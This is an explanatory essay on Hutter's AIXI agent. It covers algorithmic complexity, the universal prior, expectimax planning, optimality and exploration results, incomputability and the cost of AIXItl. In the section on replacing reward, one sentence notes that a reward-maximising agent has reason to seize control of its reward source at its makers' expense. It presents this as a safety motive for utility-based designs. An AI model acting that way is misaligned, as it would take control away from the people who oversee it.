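# AIXI and the question of whether intelligence has to be complex

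## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and described it at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The agent earns the highest possible average reward across all the worlds that a computer program could generate, with simple worlds counting for more than complicated ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI does not collect the highest reward in each separate world.

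The definition of AIXI fits on one line, though no computer can run it. Everything else that people call intelligent looks far more complicated. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons. Large language models contain billions of numbers set by training, and researchers can explain only part of what those numbers do. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) asks whether intelligence emerges from a simple system or is "something intrinsically complex". If it is complex, it is unclear how a single line could capture it.

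The puzzle matters more because AIXI is the best-known formal description of artificial general intelligence, and people are still working on it. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), a paper on a programming language, calls it the only one that exists, which is too strong, since Genewein and colleagues list several alternative frameworks. In their 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe AIXI as the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Genewein and colleagues are more guarded about its practical use. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine, and concede that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

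Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses a thought experiment about unlimited computing power to explain why he defines an agent that nobody can run. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial because a program could search every line of play, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would not be, because nobody has written down exactly what those problems are. AIXI is a proposal for stating the general problem exactly.

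### The agent and its environment

A simple example is a box with a red button, a green button, a lamp and a coin slot. In each cycle, someone presses a button, the lamp lights or stays dark, and a coin drops or does not. The person pressing the buttons is the *agent* and the box is the *environment*. The press is an *action*, the state of the lamp is an *observation*, and the coin is a *reward*, written as 1 if it drops and 0 if it does not. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

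A *policy* is a rule that maps every history of actions, observations and rewards to the next action. "Always press green" is a policy, and so is "press green until a press earns no reward, then always press red". The setup doesn't restrict how the agent chooses, so the agent can be a person, a lookup table or a neural network.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) starts with this bare model to avoid defining intelligence at the outset. The model is general enough that the observation can be a camera image and the action a limb movement. The reward can be very rare. In chess, for example, it can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. Hutter also assumes that most if not all known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some quantity. Someone who rejects that assumption will see AIXI as a model of something narrower than intelligence.

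If the agent knows how the box works and has a finite lifetime, it can find the best policy by comparing a finite number of possible behaviours. Hutter says that a fully known environment makes the problem trivial. The problem is hard when the agent faces a box it has never seen, because it must judge which kinds of box are more likely before it has any evidence. AIXI bases this judgment on the lengths of computer programs.

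### Programs and the reference machine

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary computer made of an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules for what the head does next. The design is simple, yet every serious attempt to define what a fixed procedure can compute has picked out the same class of problems as Turing's machines. An environment is *computable* if some program can generate its responses to whatever the agent does. If the responses involve chance, the program can supply their probabilities instead.

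Some of these machines are *universal*, meaning they can run any program written for any of the others. For example, a laptop with an emulator for an old games console can play every game written for that console, and the emulator is the same size whichever game you load.

There are infinitely many universal machines, and the same task can take a longer program on one than on another. To measure program lengths, we therefore have to pick one machine, called the *reference machine*, and stick to it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest thinking of it as a processor's low-level instruction set. The choice has a limited effect because, by the emulator argument, moving to another machine adds at most the length of one fixed emulator to any program. That limit can still be large, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes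 that a badly chosen set of starting weights can stop AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A program can print a string of a million zeros with a simple loop, which takes about thirty characters in a common programming language. But a program that prints a string of the same length recording flips of a fair coin, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads, almost certainly has to contain the whole record.

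The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. In symbols, with U for the reference machine, p for a program and x for the object:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The zeros have a tiny K, and the coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because few strings can be shortened by much. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The chance that a long record of coin flips can be shortened by a large amount is negligible.

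The first million binary digits of π look like coin flips, but a short program computes them. K reflects any pattern a program could exploit, even if no one has noticed it, so no program can compute K for every string. A search can find shorter and shorter programs without proving that it has found the shortest.

Hutter credits Ray Solomonoff (1964), Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (from 1966) with founding the field these ideas come from, now known as algorithmic information theory.

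### The universal prior

Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, while Occam's razor is the principle of keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction, and Rathmanner and Hutter present his answer as a way to honour both principles. It keeps every computable explanation but gives the simpler ones more weight.

The weights are the *universal prior*. An environment with Kolmogorov complexity K gets a starting weight of 2 to the minus K, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Equal weights would not work, because there are infinitely many computable environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Halving the weight with each bit keeps the total at or below one, provided that no program is the beginning of a longer program.

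Hutter also describes a more physical way to arrive at nearly the same weights, which is to run the reference machine on a program made of random coin flips. Any particular 100-bit program turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and any particular 101-bit program is half as likely. Simple outputs are common because they have short programs, which coin flips are more likely to produce.

In the box example, a program for "green always pays" might take 100 bits, and one for "green pays for the first 500 cycles, then red pays" might take 120. The first program then starts with 2^20 times the weight of the second, or about a million to one. If thirty green presses bring thirty coins, both programs have predicted this perfectly, so the ratio between their weights doesn't change, and green remains the better bet for press thirty-one. If green stops paying at cycle 501 and red starts, the evidence rules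 out the first program, and the second program's share of the total weight rises. *Solomonoff induction* is this procedure of updating the universal prior on whatever has happened so far and predicting from the result.

The method's total error is limited on any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability the method gave to the digit that came next. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors, added up over the whole sequence, come to at most about 0.35 times the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347, so the method can give the correct next digit a probability of one half or less fewer than 1,400 times. A similar bound holds when the source is random but computable. These bounds apply only to prediction, where nothing the predictor does affects what comes next.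 AIXI applies the same weighting to an agent whose actions do affect what comes next.

### Three senses of complexity

Calling intelligence simple or complex can mean several things. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd write that capturing everything people mean by complexity would take a great many concepts. Three of them are enough for the argument over AIXI.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify an agent. This is the agent's Kolmogorov complexity, and a one-line definition looks simple in this sense. *Resource use* is the time and memory the agent needs to choose an action. *Internal organisation* is the number of distinct, interacting parts and kinds of stored knowledge the agent has while it runs. This last sense is the vaguest and has no agreed unit, but it may be what most people mean when they call a brain complex.

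Description length does not determine how much computation something takes. A loop that counts to 10^30 can be written in one line of code, but a computer that counts a billion numbers a second would need about 30 trillion years to finish it, more than two thousand times the present age of the universe. A printed table of logarithms fills a book, but using it only requires turning to the right page.

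Chess shows the same trade within a single task. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon considered both extremes in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, goes over the arithmetic. One machine searches every possible continuation to the end of the game. Its program is short, little more than the rules of chess and an instruction to pick the best outcome, but there are about 10^120 continuations. At one per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years. The other machine has a dictionary that lists the right move for each of roughly 10^43 possible positions. It needs one look-up per move and more entries than anyone could ever store. The two machines could follow the same policy and play identical games. (The dictionary is an awkward case for Kolmogorov complexity, because the short search program could in principle print it.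 Its shortest description is brief, and what is enormous is the form in which one can use it quickly.)

Neither machine has much internal organisation. The dictionary's entries do not interact, and the search repeats one operation. A record of a million coin flips has a very long description but no organisation. This is why Gell-Mann and Lloyd prefer a measure they call effective complexity, the length of a compressed description of only a thing's regularities, not its random features. The coin flips score close to zero on this measure, which fits the ordinary use of "complex" much better than K does. A railway network is complex in the organisational sense because its signals, timetables, depots and staff all depend on one another, and it would stay so even if someone found a very compact way to describe it.

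AIXI sits oddly on these scales. Its description is very short, at least once one has chosen a reference machine. Its running cost is beyond any computer. Whether it has any internal organisation is hard even to ask of something that never runs, though the programs it ranges over include some as intricate as one likes. A brain, by contrast, chooses an action in a fraction of a second and is plainly full of specialised, interacting parts. Much of the disagreement about what AIXI shows comes from people who have different scales in mind, but not all of it does. There are five main views:

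- Intelligence is simple at root: ideal rational behaviour has a short description, and abilities such as planning, reasoning and creativity follow from it.
- Any powerful agent that can actually be built must be complex, because a computable agent can succeed across a wide range of environments only if its own program is long.
- Limited time and memory force elaborate organisation, so the specialised parts and shortcuts of real minds are the price of having to act soon and cheaply.
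- AIXI's simplicity depends on the language of description, and one line is short only because the notation and the reference machine already contain a great deal.
- A short description says little about what goes on inside, since a brief specification can pick out a process of any intricacy.

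## How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter builds AIXI in two steps. He first writes down the agent that would do best if it knew its environment, which is ordinary decision theory. He then replaces the known environment with the universal prior, so that the agent plans against every computable environment at once. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter puts the result on a single line:

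a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{p : U(p, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−length(p))

The current cycle is k, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. In each cycle, a is the action, o is the observation and r is the reward. U is the reference machine, and p is a program. "Arg max" means "the action that makes what follows as large as possible".

### Reading the line from the inside out

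The innermost sum, at the far right, runs over programs. It includes every program that, when run on the reference machine with the actions a_1 to a_m as input, prints exactly the observations and rewards o_1r_1 to o_mr_m. The program must print each observation and reward before it reads the next action, so its output cannot depend on later actions. Each included program contributes 2 raised to the power of minus its length. The total is the weight that the universal prior gives to one complete history of actions, observations and rewards.

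In cycle 500, for example, AIXI drops from the sum any program that would have produced a different history over the first 499 cycles. This is the only way AIXI learns. The sum also covers environments that involve chance, although every program in it is deterministic. A box that pays out on the flip of a fair coin corresponds to many programs, each with its own fixed list of heads and tails, and AIXI gradually eliminates the ones that don't match the flips so far.

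The square bracket contains the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. A reward in the last cycle counts as much as an equal reward in the next cycle.

The rest of the formula alternates between maxima and sums, with one pair for each remaining cycle. Each maximum selects the best action, and each sum averages over the environment's possible responses. Computer scientists call this *expectimax*. Chess programs look ahead in a similar way, but they assume the opponent will make the strongest reply, while AIXI takes an average. The calculation starts with the last cycle and works back to the present, because the value of an action now depends on how well the agent can act later.

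### A case small enough to work by hand

The box in this example again has two buttons, now called left and right. The agent acts for two cycles, each press earns a coin or nothing, and only three programs could be running the box. Real programs would be far longer and infinite in number, which is one reason no computer can carry out the real sum.

| Program | Length | Weight | Pays in cycle 1 for | Pays in cycle 2 for |
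|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/16 | left | left |
| B | 3 bits | 2/16 | right | right |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | left | right |

Suppose AIXI presses left first. A coin drops under A and C. If a coin drops and AIXI presses left again, it ends with two coins under A and one under C, which is worth 2 × 4/16 + 1 × 1/16 = 9/16. Switching to right would be worth 1 × 4/16 + 2 × 1/16 = 6/16, so AIXI would press left again. If no coin drops, the box must be running B, and pressing right earns one coin, worth 2/16. Starting with left is therefore worth 9/16 + 2/16 = 11/16.

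Now suppose AIXI presses right first. If it gets a coin, B is the only remaining possibility, and pressing right again brings the total to two coins, worth 2 × 2/16 = 4/16. If it gets no coin, A and C remain possible. Pressing left is then better because A has four times the weight of C, and doing so is worth 4/16. Starting with right is therefore worth 4/16 + 4/16 = 8/16.

AIXI presses left. (The three weights add up to 7/16, not 1. Dividing by 7/16 gives about 1.57 expected coins for left and 1.14 for right, but Hutter leaves the division out because it doesn't change which is larger.) If a coin drops, B is ruled out, and A has 4/5 of the remaining weight and C has 1/5. AIXI then presses left again, because the expected reward is 0.8 coins for left and 0.2 for right.

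AIXI beats every other policy on the weighted average, but it doesn't always get the most coins possible. It gets two coins if the box runs A and one if it runs B or C, while someone who knew the program would get two every time.

The example also shows why the maxima and sums have to alternate. An agent that had to choose both presses in advance could do no better than pressing left twice, which is worth 9/16. The extra 2/16 comes entirely from being able to switch to right when the first press earns nothing, and the equation has no separate rule for this switch.

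### Where exploration comes from

Any agent that learns from experience has to decide when to give up a safe reward to find out about something else. Many learning programs have an added rule for this, such as taking a random action every tenth cycle, but AIXI does not. The two-cycle example doesn't show this trade-off, because either button separates B from the other two programs equally well.

The number of cycles left can decide whether AIXI tries an uncertain button. Suppose a different box has a left button that always pays half a coin. The right button pays a full coin every time under one program and nothing under another. The second program is two bits shorter, so it starts with 4/5 of the weight. Over m cycles, always pressing left earns m/2. Trying right once and then staying with the better button earns m with probability 1/5 and (m − 1)/2 with probability 4/5, which averages 0.6m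 − 0.4. With two cycles left, AIXI presses left, since 0.8 is less than 1. With four, the two plans tie. With ten, it tries right first, since 5.6 is more than 5.

In this calculation, information has value only through the rewards it leads to later. AIXI explores whenever doing so increases expected reward under its own prior, which may mean less exploration than an outsider would like. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) warns against the common misreading that AIXI only exploits what it already knows.

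### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this phrase into a number. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where μ runs over the computable environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect there. To keep the sum finite, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

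Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude learner scores higher. It keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, follows the table nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. But it considers only the next reward, so it does badly in Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down afterwards gives a much larger reward than resting. The crude learner hardly ever climbs. An agent that adds up the next two rewards before choosing does climb, and it scores higher.

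AIXI gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure by construction. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its rewards over all environments, which equals its expected reward in a single weighted mixture of those environments. AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward in that mixture, provided that the measure and the agent use the same reference machine and treat future rewards in the same way. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

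So the top score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Accepting the definition already means accepting that AIXI is intelligent, so anyone who doubts that conclusion can question the definition. The measure does add a scale for comparing other agents, and Genewein and colleagues use it this way when they treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Leike proves that computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, as long as distant rewards count for less and less. Such a policy follows a table of what AIXI would do in every possible history of, say, the first thousand cycles, then repeats a single action forever. The table would be impossibly large, and someone would first have to find out what AIXI does. Still, an agent with almost the maximum score might learn nothing after its table runs out.

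### What AIXI is known to achieve

The limit on Solomonoff induction's total error holds only for a passive predictor. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, points out that AIXI's optimality is harder to prove because AIXI is active. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, but an agent that presses left doesn't see what would have happened if it had pressed right.

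One remaining guarantee is that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of how much reward it will get by continuing to act as it does converges to the true figure. Leike stresses that the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, not those it passes up. For example, an agent that has pressed left for a million cycles may know exactly how much reward that brings but still be badly wrong about what it would get by pressing right.

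AIXI is also, by definition, optimal on average under its own prior, which is the same as having maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence.

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. For some years this seemed to be further support for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, removed most of the result's value by proving that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does. Suppose a rival does better than "always press green" in some environment. At some point the rival must press red where the other policy presses green, and some computable environment gives rewards forever after green at that point and never after red. The rival does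 worse in that environment, so "always press green" is Pareto optimal too.

A more useful theorem of Hutter's gives conditions under which AIXI learns to act as well as possible. Legg and Hutter took it to mean that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever any general agent could. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because its original wording doesn't make clear which agent's experience it refers to. Read carefully, it guarantees that AIXI will act well given a history that contains enough exploration, but not that AIXI will do that exploring itself. The conditions hold only in some restricted settings. They hold, for example, in environments with finitely many states where no mistake is permanent, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages.

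### Orseau's negative result

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, over time, the reward it can still expect approaches what the best policy for that environment could expect from the same point. In a weak version, the shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, recount that Hutter had conjectured a much stronger result for the general case, that AIXI satisfies the weak version in every computable environment, and that Orseau refuted this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

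Leike gives a short proof that uses another box. Choosing left pays half a coin every time. Choosing right starts a stretch without coins that lasts long enough to use up nearly all the future reward the agent still cares about, and then the box returns to its starting state.

AIXI eventually presses right for the last time. If it kept going back to right forever, its true expected reward would be close to zero each time it did so. Its estimates converge to the truth along the path it takes, so they would approach zero too. But the program that really runs the box predicts every coin correctly and never loses weight, and under that program pressing left would always earn half a coin per cycle. AIXI's estimate therefore can't fall below a fixed positive amount, which contradicts its approaching zero.

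Now take a second box that behaves like the first until AIXI has stopped pressing right. From then on, pressing right leads to a full coin per cycle for ever. AIXI has seen nothing that distinguishes the two boxes, so it never presses right again and keeps collecting half a coin per cycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reward stays 1/2 below what was possible. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The result applies to any fixed prior, so better starting weights do not remove the effect.

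How damaging this is depends on what one wants from an ideal agent. In a story Legg and Hutter told before Orseau's proof, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Each "Yes" wins the note, but unknown to the player, answering "Yes" in round thirteen means being shot. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player could know. By the same reasoning, an agent that has lost a great deal on the right button and sees no sign of change may be acting intelligently when it avoids that button.

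Agents that do meet the standard have to take risks to do so. One of them, BayesExp, switches between AIXI's behaviour and phases in which it only gathers information. Leike and Hutter note that it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous". It seems odd to call an agent ideally intelligent if it must keep testing known dangers, such as whether cliffs are still deadly. Orseau's result may therefore not be a flaw that a better design would fix.

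Leike examines eight notions of optimality and finds that only asymptotic optimality is nontrivial, achievable, and independent of the choice of prior. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It is still optimal on average under its own weights, so the case for AIXI as an ideal rests heavily on those weights being reasonable, and some choices of reference machine make them very unreasonable.

The agents that explore enough to succeed where AIXI fails are not much more complicated to define. *Thompson sampling*, which takes three lines to write down, picks one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment. Kim (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proves an approximate version of this property for an agent that predicts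 the value of its actions without modelling the environment. However, Lattimore and Hutter show that no asymptotically optimal agent can be computable, so a short definition does not make such an agent possible to run.

### Choices the equation does not settle

Hutter says that AIXI's behaviour is completely determined by the reference machine, the lifetime m, and the finite sets of possible actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward). If two actions tie for the best value, AIXI also needs a rule for choosing between them, but the choice does not affect expected reward under the prior.

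The action and percept sets seem the least problematic of these choices. They define the actions the agent can take and the inputs it can receive. A robot with cameras and motors needs different sets from a chess program, but the equation stays the same. Keeping the sets finite and the rewards bounded helps guarantee that a best policy exists.

The lifetime matters more. In the exploration example above, AIXI tried the unknown button when it had ten cycles left but not when it had two. A fixed m also requires someone to decide in advance when the agent's life ends. The usual alternative is to drop the end date and *discount* future rewards, so that later ones count for less. The most common scheme multiplies a reward's value by a constant, such as 0.95, for each cycle of delay. With that constant, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and 0.004 if it is a hundred away,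 and the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead.

Legg and Hutter object that any constant planning distance rules out some tasks. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They consider dividing the reward in cycle i by i², which makes the agent look ahead roughly in proportion to its age, much as a person of twenty might plan for the next twenty years. For their measure, they drop discounting and require the total reward in each environment to stay below 1, so the environments rather than the agent determine how rewards are weighted over time.

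How far ahead AIXI plans also affects what can be proved about it. The proof that AIXI learns to act optimally in environments where it can recover from mistakes requires its planning distance to grow over time. Leike shows that if the distance stays constant, a bad prior can make the agent behave poorly forever. The largest open choice is the reference machine, and the argument over whether AIXI's simplicity is real depends mostly on that choice.

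### Replacing reward

The square bracket is the only part of the equation that makes AIXI maximise reward. Elsewhere, a reward is one more signal that the programs have to print, and both the sum over programs and the alternation of maxima and averages would work with observations alone. This suggests putting something else in the bracket. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) is an early proposal of this kind, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops the idea in general. Its agent has a *utility function*, which gives a number to every possible history, and chooses actions to maximise the expected value of that number, so the environment need not send any reward.

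Part of their motive is safety. An agent built to maximize a reward signal has reason to seize control of whatever produces the signal, even at its makers' expense, and a utility function that people can specify might avoid this. Orseau has studied agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. These agents don't have to weigh exploring against earning reward, and Leike notes that, unlike AIXI, they learn the value even of actions they don't take.

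Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which guarantees that a best policy exists. Continuity roughly means that what happens in the very distant future can make only a very small difference to the utility. In their example of a utility function that isn't continuous, an agent gets a single reward, the first time it presses a certain button, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so in cycle t. Pressing in cycle 10 earns 0.9 and pressing in cycle 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more cycle is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best.

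Some programs in the universal mixture print a few responses and then compute forever without printing another, and no procedure can filter them all out. When AIXI adds up its rewards as they arrive, a program that stops printing adds no further reward, and many researchers interpret this as the agent's death. If a general utility function replaces reward, there is no built-in zero, so someone has to decide how much a history that breaks off is worth. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing output could represent ignorance about what comes next rather than death, and they examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation.

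The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each cycle's reward counts half as much as the previous one's. If the end means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the end means ignorance, the worst that can follow is the smallest reward possible in this example, which is 1 per cycle. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose it. When the lowest possible reward is 0, as in Hutter's usual setting, the two readings give the same value for every policy.

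## What it would cost to compute AIXI

AIXI is *incomputable*, which means no program can finish calculating the weights AIXI uses to plan, even with unlimited time and memory. If AIXI considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, a computer could finish the calculation in principle, but each action could take far longer than the age of the universe.

### Why no program can finish the sum

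To choose a button, AIXI needs the total weight of all the programs that would print a particular history. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approach this total from below. The method runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−length) for each one that finishes printing the history. The running total never falls, and it gets as close to the true weight as you like.

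Nobody can tell when to stop the calculation. Suppose a 20-bit program has run for a billion steps without printing its next symbol. It might print a coin on the next step, which would raise the total by about a millionth, or it might run forever without printing anything more. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can settle such questions.

No cleverer method can avoid the waiting. Suppose a program could compute the universal prior's predictions exactly. Another program could then use them to print 0 whenever the prior gives 1 a probability of more than one half, and 1 otherwise. The prior would give each printed digit a probability of at most one half, so it would give the first 501 digits a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁰¹. But if the printing program is, say, 500 bits long, the prior must give its output a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, however many digits it prints. These bounds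 contradict each other, so no program can compute the predictions exactly.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies a similar trick to the agent itself. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, another program could run a box that pays nothing as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a full coin in every cycle once it does anything else. AIXI never gets a coin from this box, and since its estimates converge to the truth along the path it takes, the reward it expects approaches zero. But the program that runs the box never loses weight, and under that program any other action would earn a coin in every later cycle. Eventually another action must look better to AIXI, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI keeps to the unpaid path. The proof works for every reference machine.

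For any fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table that some program could print, but no program can take an arbitrary lifetime as input and return the right actions.

### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable things are further out of reach than others. Logicians sort them into levels called the *arithmetical hierarchy*. Three questions about a program show the levels that matter for AIXI:

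- *Will it print another symbol within a billion steps?* This is computable, because one can run the program and look.
- *Will it ever print another symbol?* This is *limit computable*. A procedure can guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if a symbol appears. Its guesses settle on the right answer, but as long as the guess is "no", nobody knows whether it is final.
- *Will it go on printing symbols forever?* This is harder still. No procedure makes guesses that settle on the right answer for every program. One would need a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that always knows whether a program will ever print another symbol.

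Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. A limit computable agent has an *anytime algorithm*, which you can stop at any point to take its current answer, and that answer will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough. Ordinary computers cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy this way.

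Solomonoff induction meets this standard. The probability of the next symbol is one weight divided by another, and a computer can approximate both weights from below. Their ratio may rise and fall, but it converges. AIXI's estimate of an action's value also converges, provided that AIXI counts rewards as they arrive.

Choosing between actions is harder because of ties. Suppose pressing left is worth 0.6 and pressing right is worth 0.5. Once both estimates are within 0.04 of the truth, left's estimate stays ahead. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the lead may keep changing forever. Either button would do equally well, but a rule such as "press left if they tie" doesn't help, because no finite amount of calculation can distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference.

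For infinite lifetimes, Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in histories that never end, so it depends on which programs will go on printing forever. It can also lead to odd choices. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the environment continues without any further reward. An agent following the original definition chooses the tiny reward. Counting rewards as they arrive corrects this choice and makes the agent easier to compute.

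With that change, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable. The margin can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages, so the agent gives up very little. Even a finite table of actions can reach a nearly maximal Legg-Hutter score, but this standard is stricter because the agent has to be within the margin after every possible history.

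These results correct Hutter's claim in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's actions are limit computable. Three years later, he and Leike announced that AIXI is not limit computable. For infinite lifetimes under the original definition, they prove that AIXI is not limit computable with some reference machines. For the finite lifetime in the one-line formula, they prove that exact AIXI is at most one level above limit computable, but not that it is that hard. The journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), accordingly claims matching lower bounds only "in most cases". Hutter's original claim therefore holds for the version with a margin and remains unproved for exact AIXI with a finite lifetime.

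Learning, rather than planning, makes AIXI incomputable. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and always produces a next observation and reward, an ordinary program can find actions within any chosen margin of the best.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses *reflective AIXI*, a relative of AIXI that also considers environments with access to a special kind of oracle. One such oracle is limit computable, which gives the agent a randomized anytime algorithm. The paper calls this a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself, though reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power.

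Limit computability is not much comfort to an engineer. Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

### How planning grows

AIXI's definition takes no account of computing time. Hutter gives the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher that anyone who finds the two prime factors of a very large public number can break. A short program can find them by trying every possibility, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn to read the messages, even though the program might run for longer than the universe has existed. Hutter regards this separation of learning speed from computing time as one of the ideas that made an elegant theory possible.

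Expectimax would be too slow to run even if the weights were already known. Suppose an agent has two buttons and each press either produces a coin or doesn't. There are four possible paths through one cycle, 16 through two, and 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, through fifty. A computer that checked a billion paths per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose the first action.

The number of paths is the product of the number of actions and the number of percepts, raised to the power of the number of cycles. An agent with ten actions and a thousand possible percepts has more than 10^30 paths after eight cycles. An agent that sees through a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels has more than that after one cycle, because the camera can produce 2^100 different images.

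Hutter first considers keeping expectimax and limiting the environments to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. The number of steps needed to choose each action is then the number of paths times 2^l times t. With two buttons, fifty cycles and l = 100, that is about 1.6 × 10^60 times t. He rejects this design partly because it needs so much computation, and partly because it guarantees only an agent that beats other agents planning by brute force, and a chess program that relies on brute force plays very poorly when it has to move in a reasonable time.

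### AIXItl

AIXItl avoids expectimax by searching through agents instead of environments. Each agent is a program that outputs an action in every cycle, along with an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on, averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

The obvious problem is that a useless program could print an enormous estimate. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a mathematical proof that its estimates never exceed the true expected reward. Estimates that are too low are acceptable. The procedure runs as follows:

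1. Write out every string of a certain length, l_P bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps. Give an estimate of 0 to any program that hasn't answered by then.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, pass the resulting percept to all the programs, and go back to step 3.

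There are roughly 2^l programs to run for t steps each, so a cycle takes time of order t × 2^l. For l = 100, this is about 1.3 × 10^30 times t, yet 100 bits is only enough for about twelve typed characters. A program of a thousand characters has 8,000 bits, which raises the factor multiplying t to about 10^2408.

The proof search happens only once, but it takes even more computation. Its running time is of order l_P² × 2^(l_P), where l_P is the maximum proof length, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. If l_P is 1,000, the search takes about 10^307 steps before AIXItl takes its first action.

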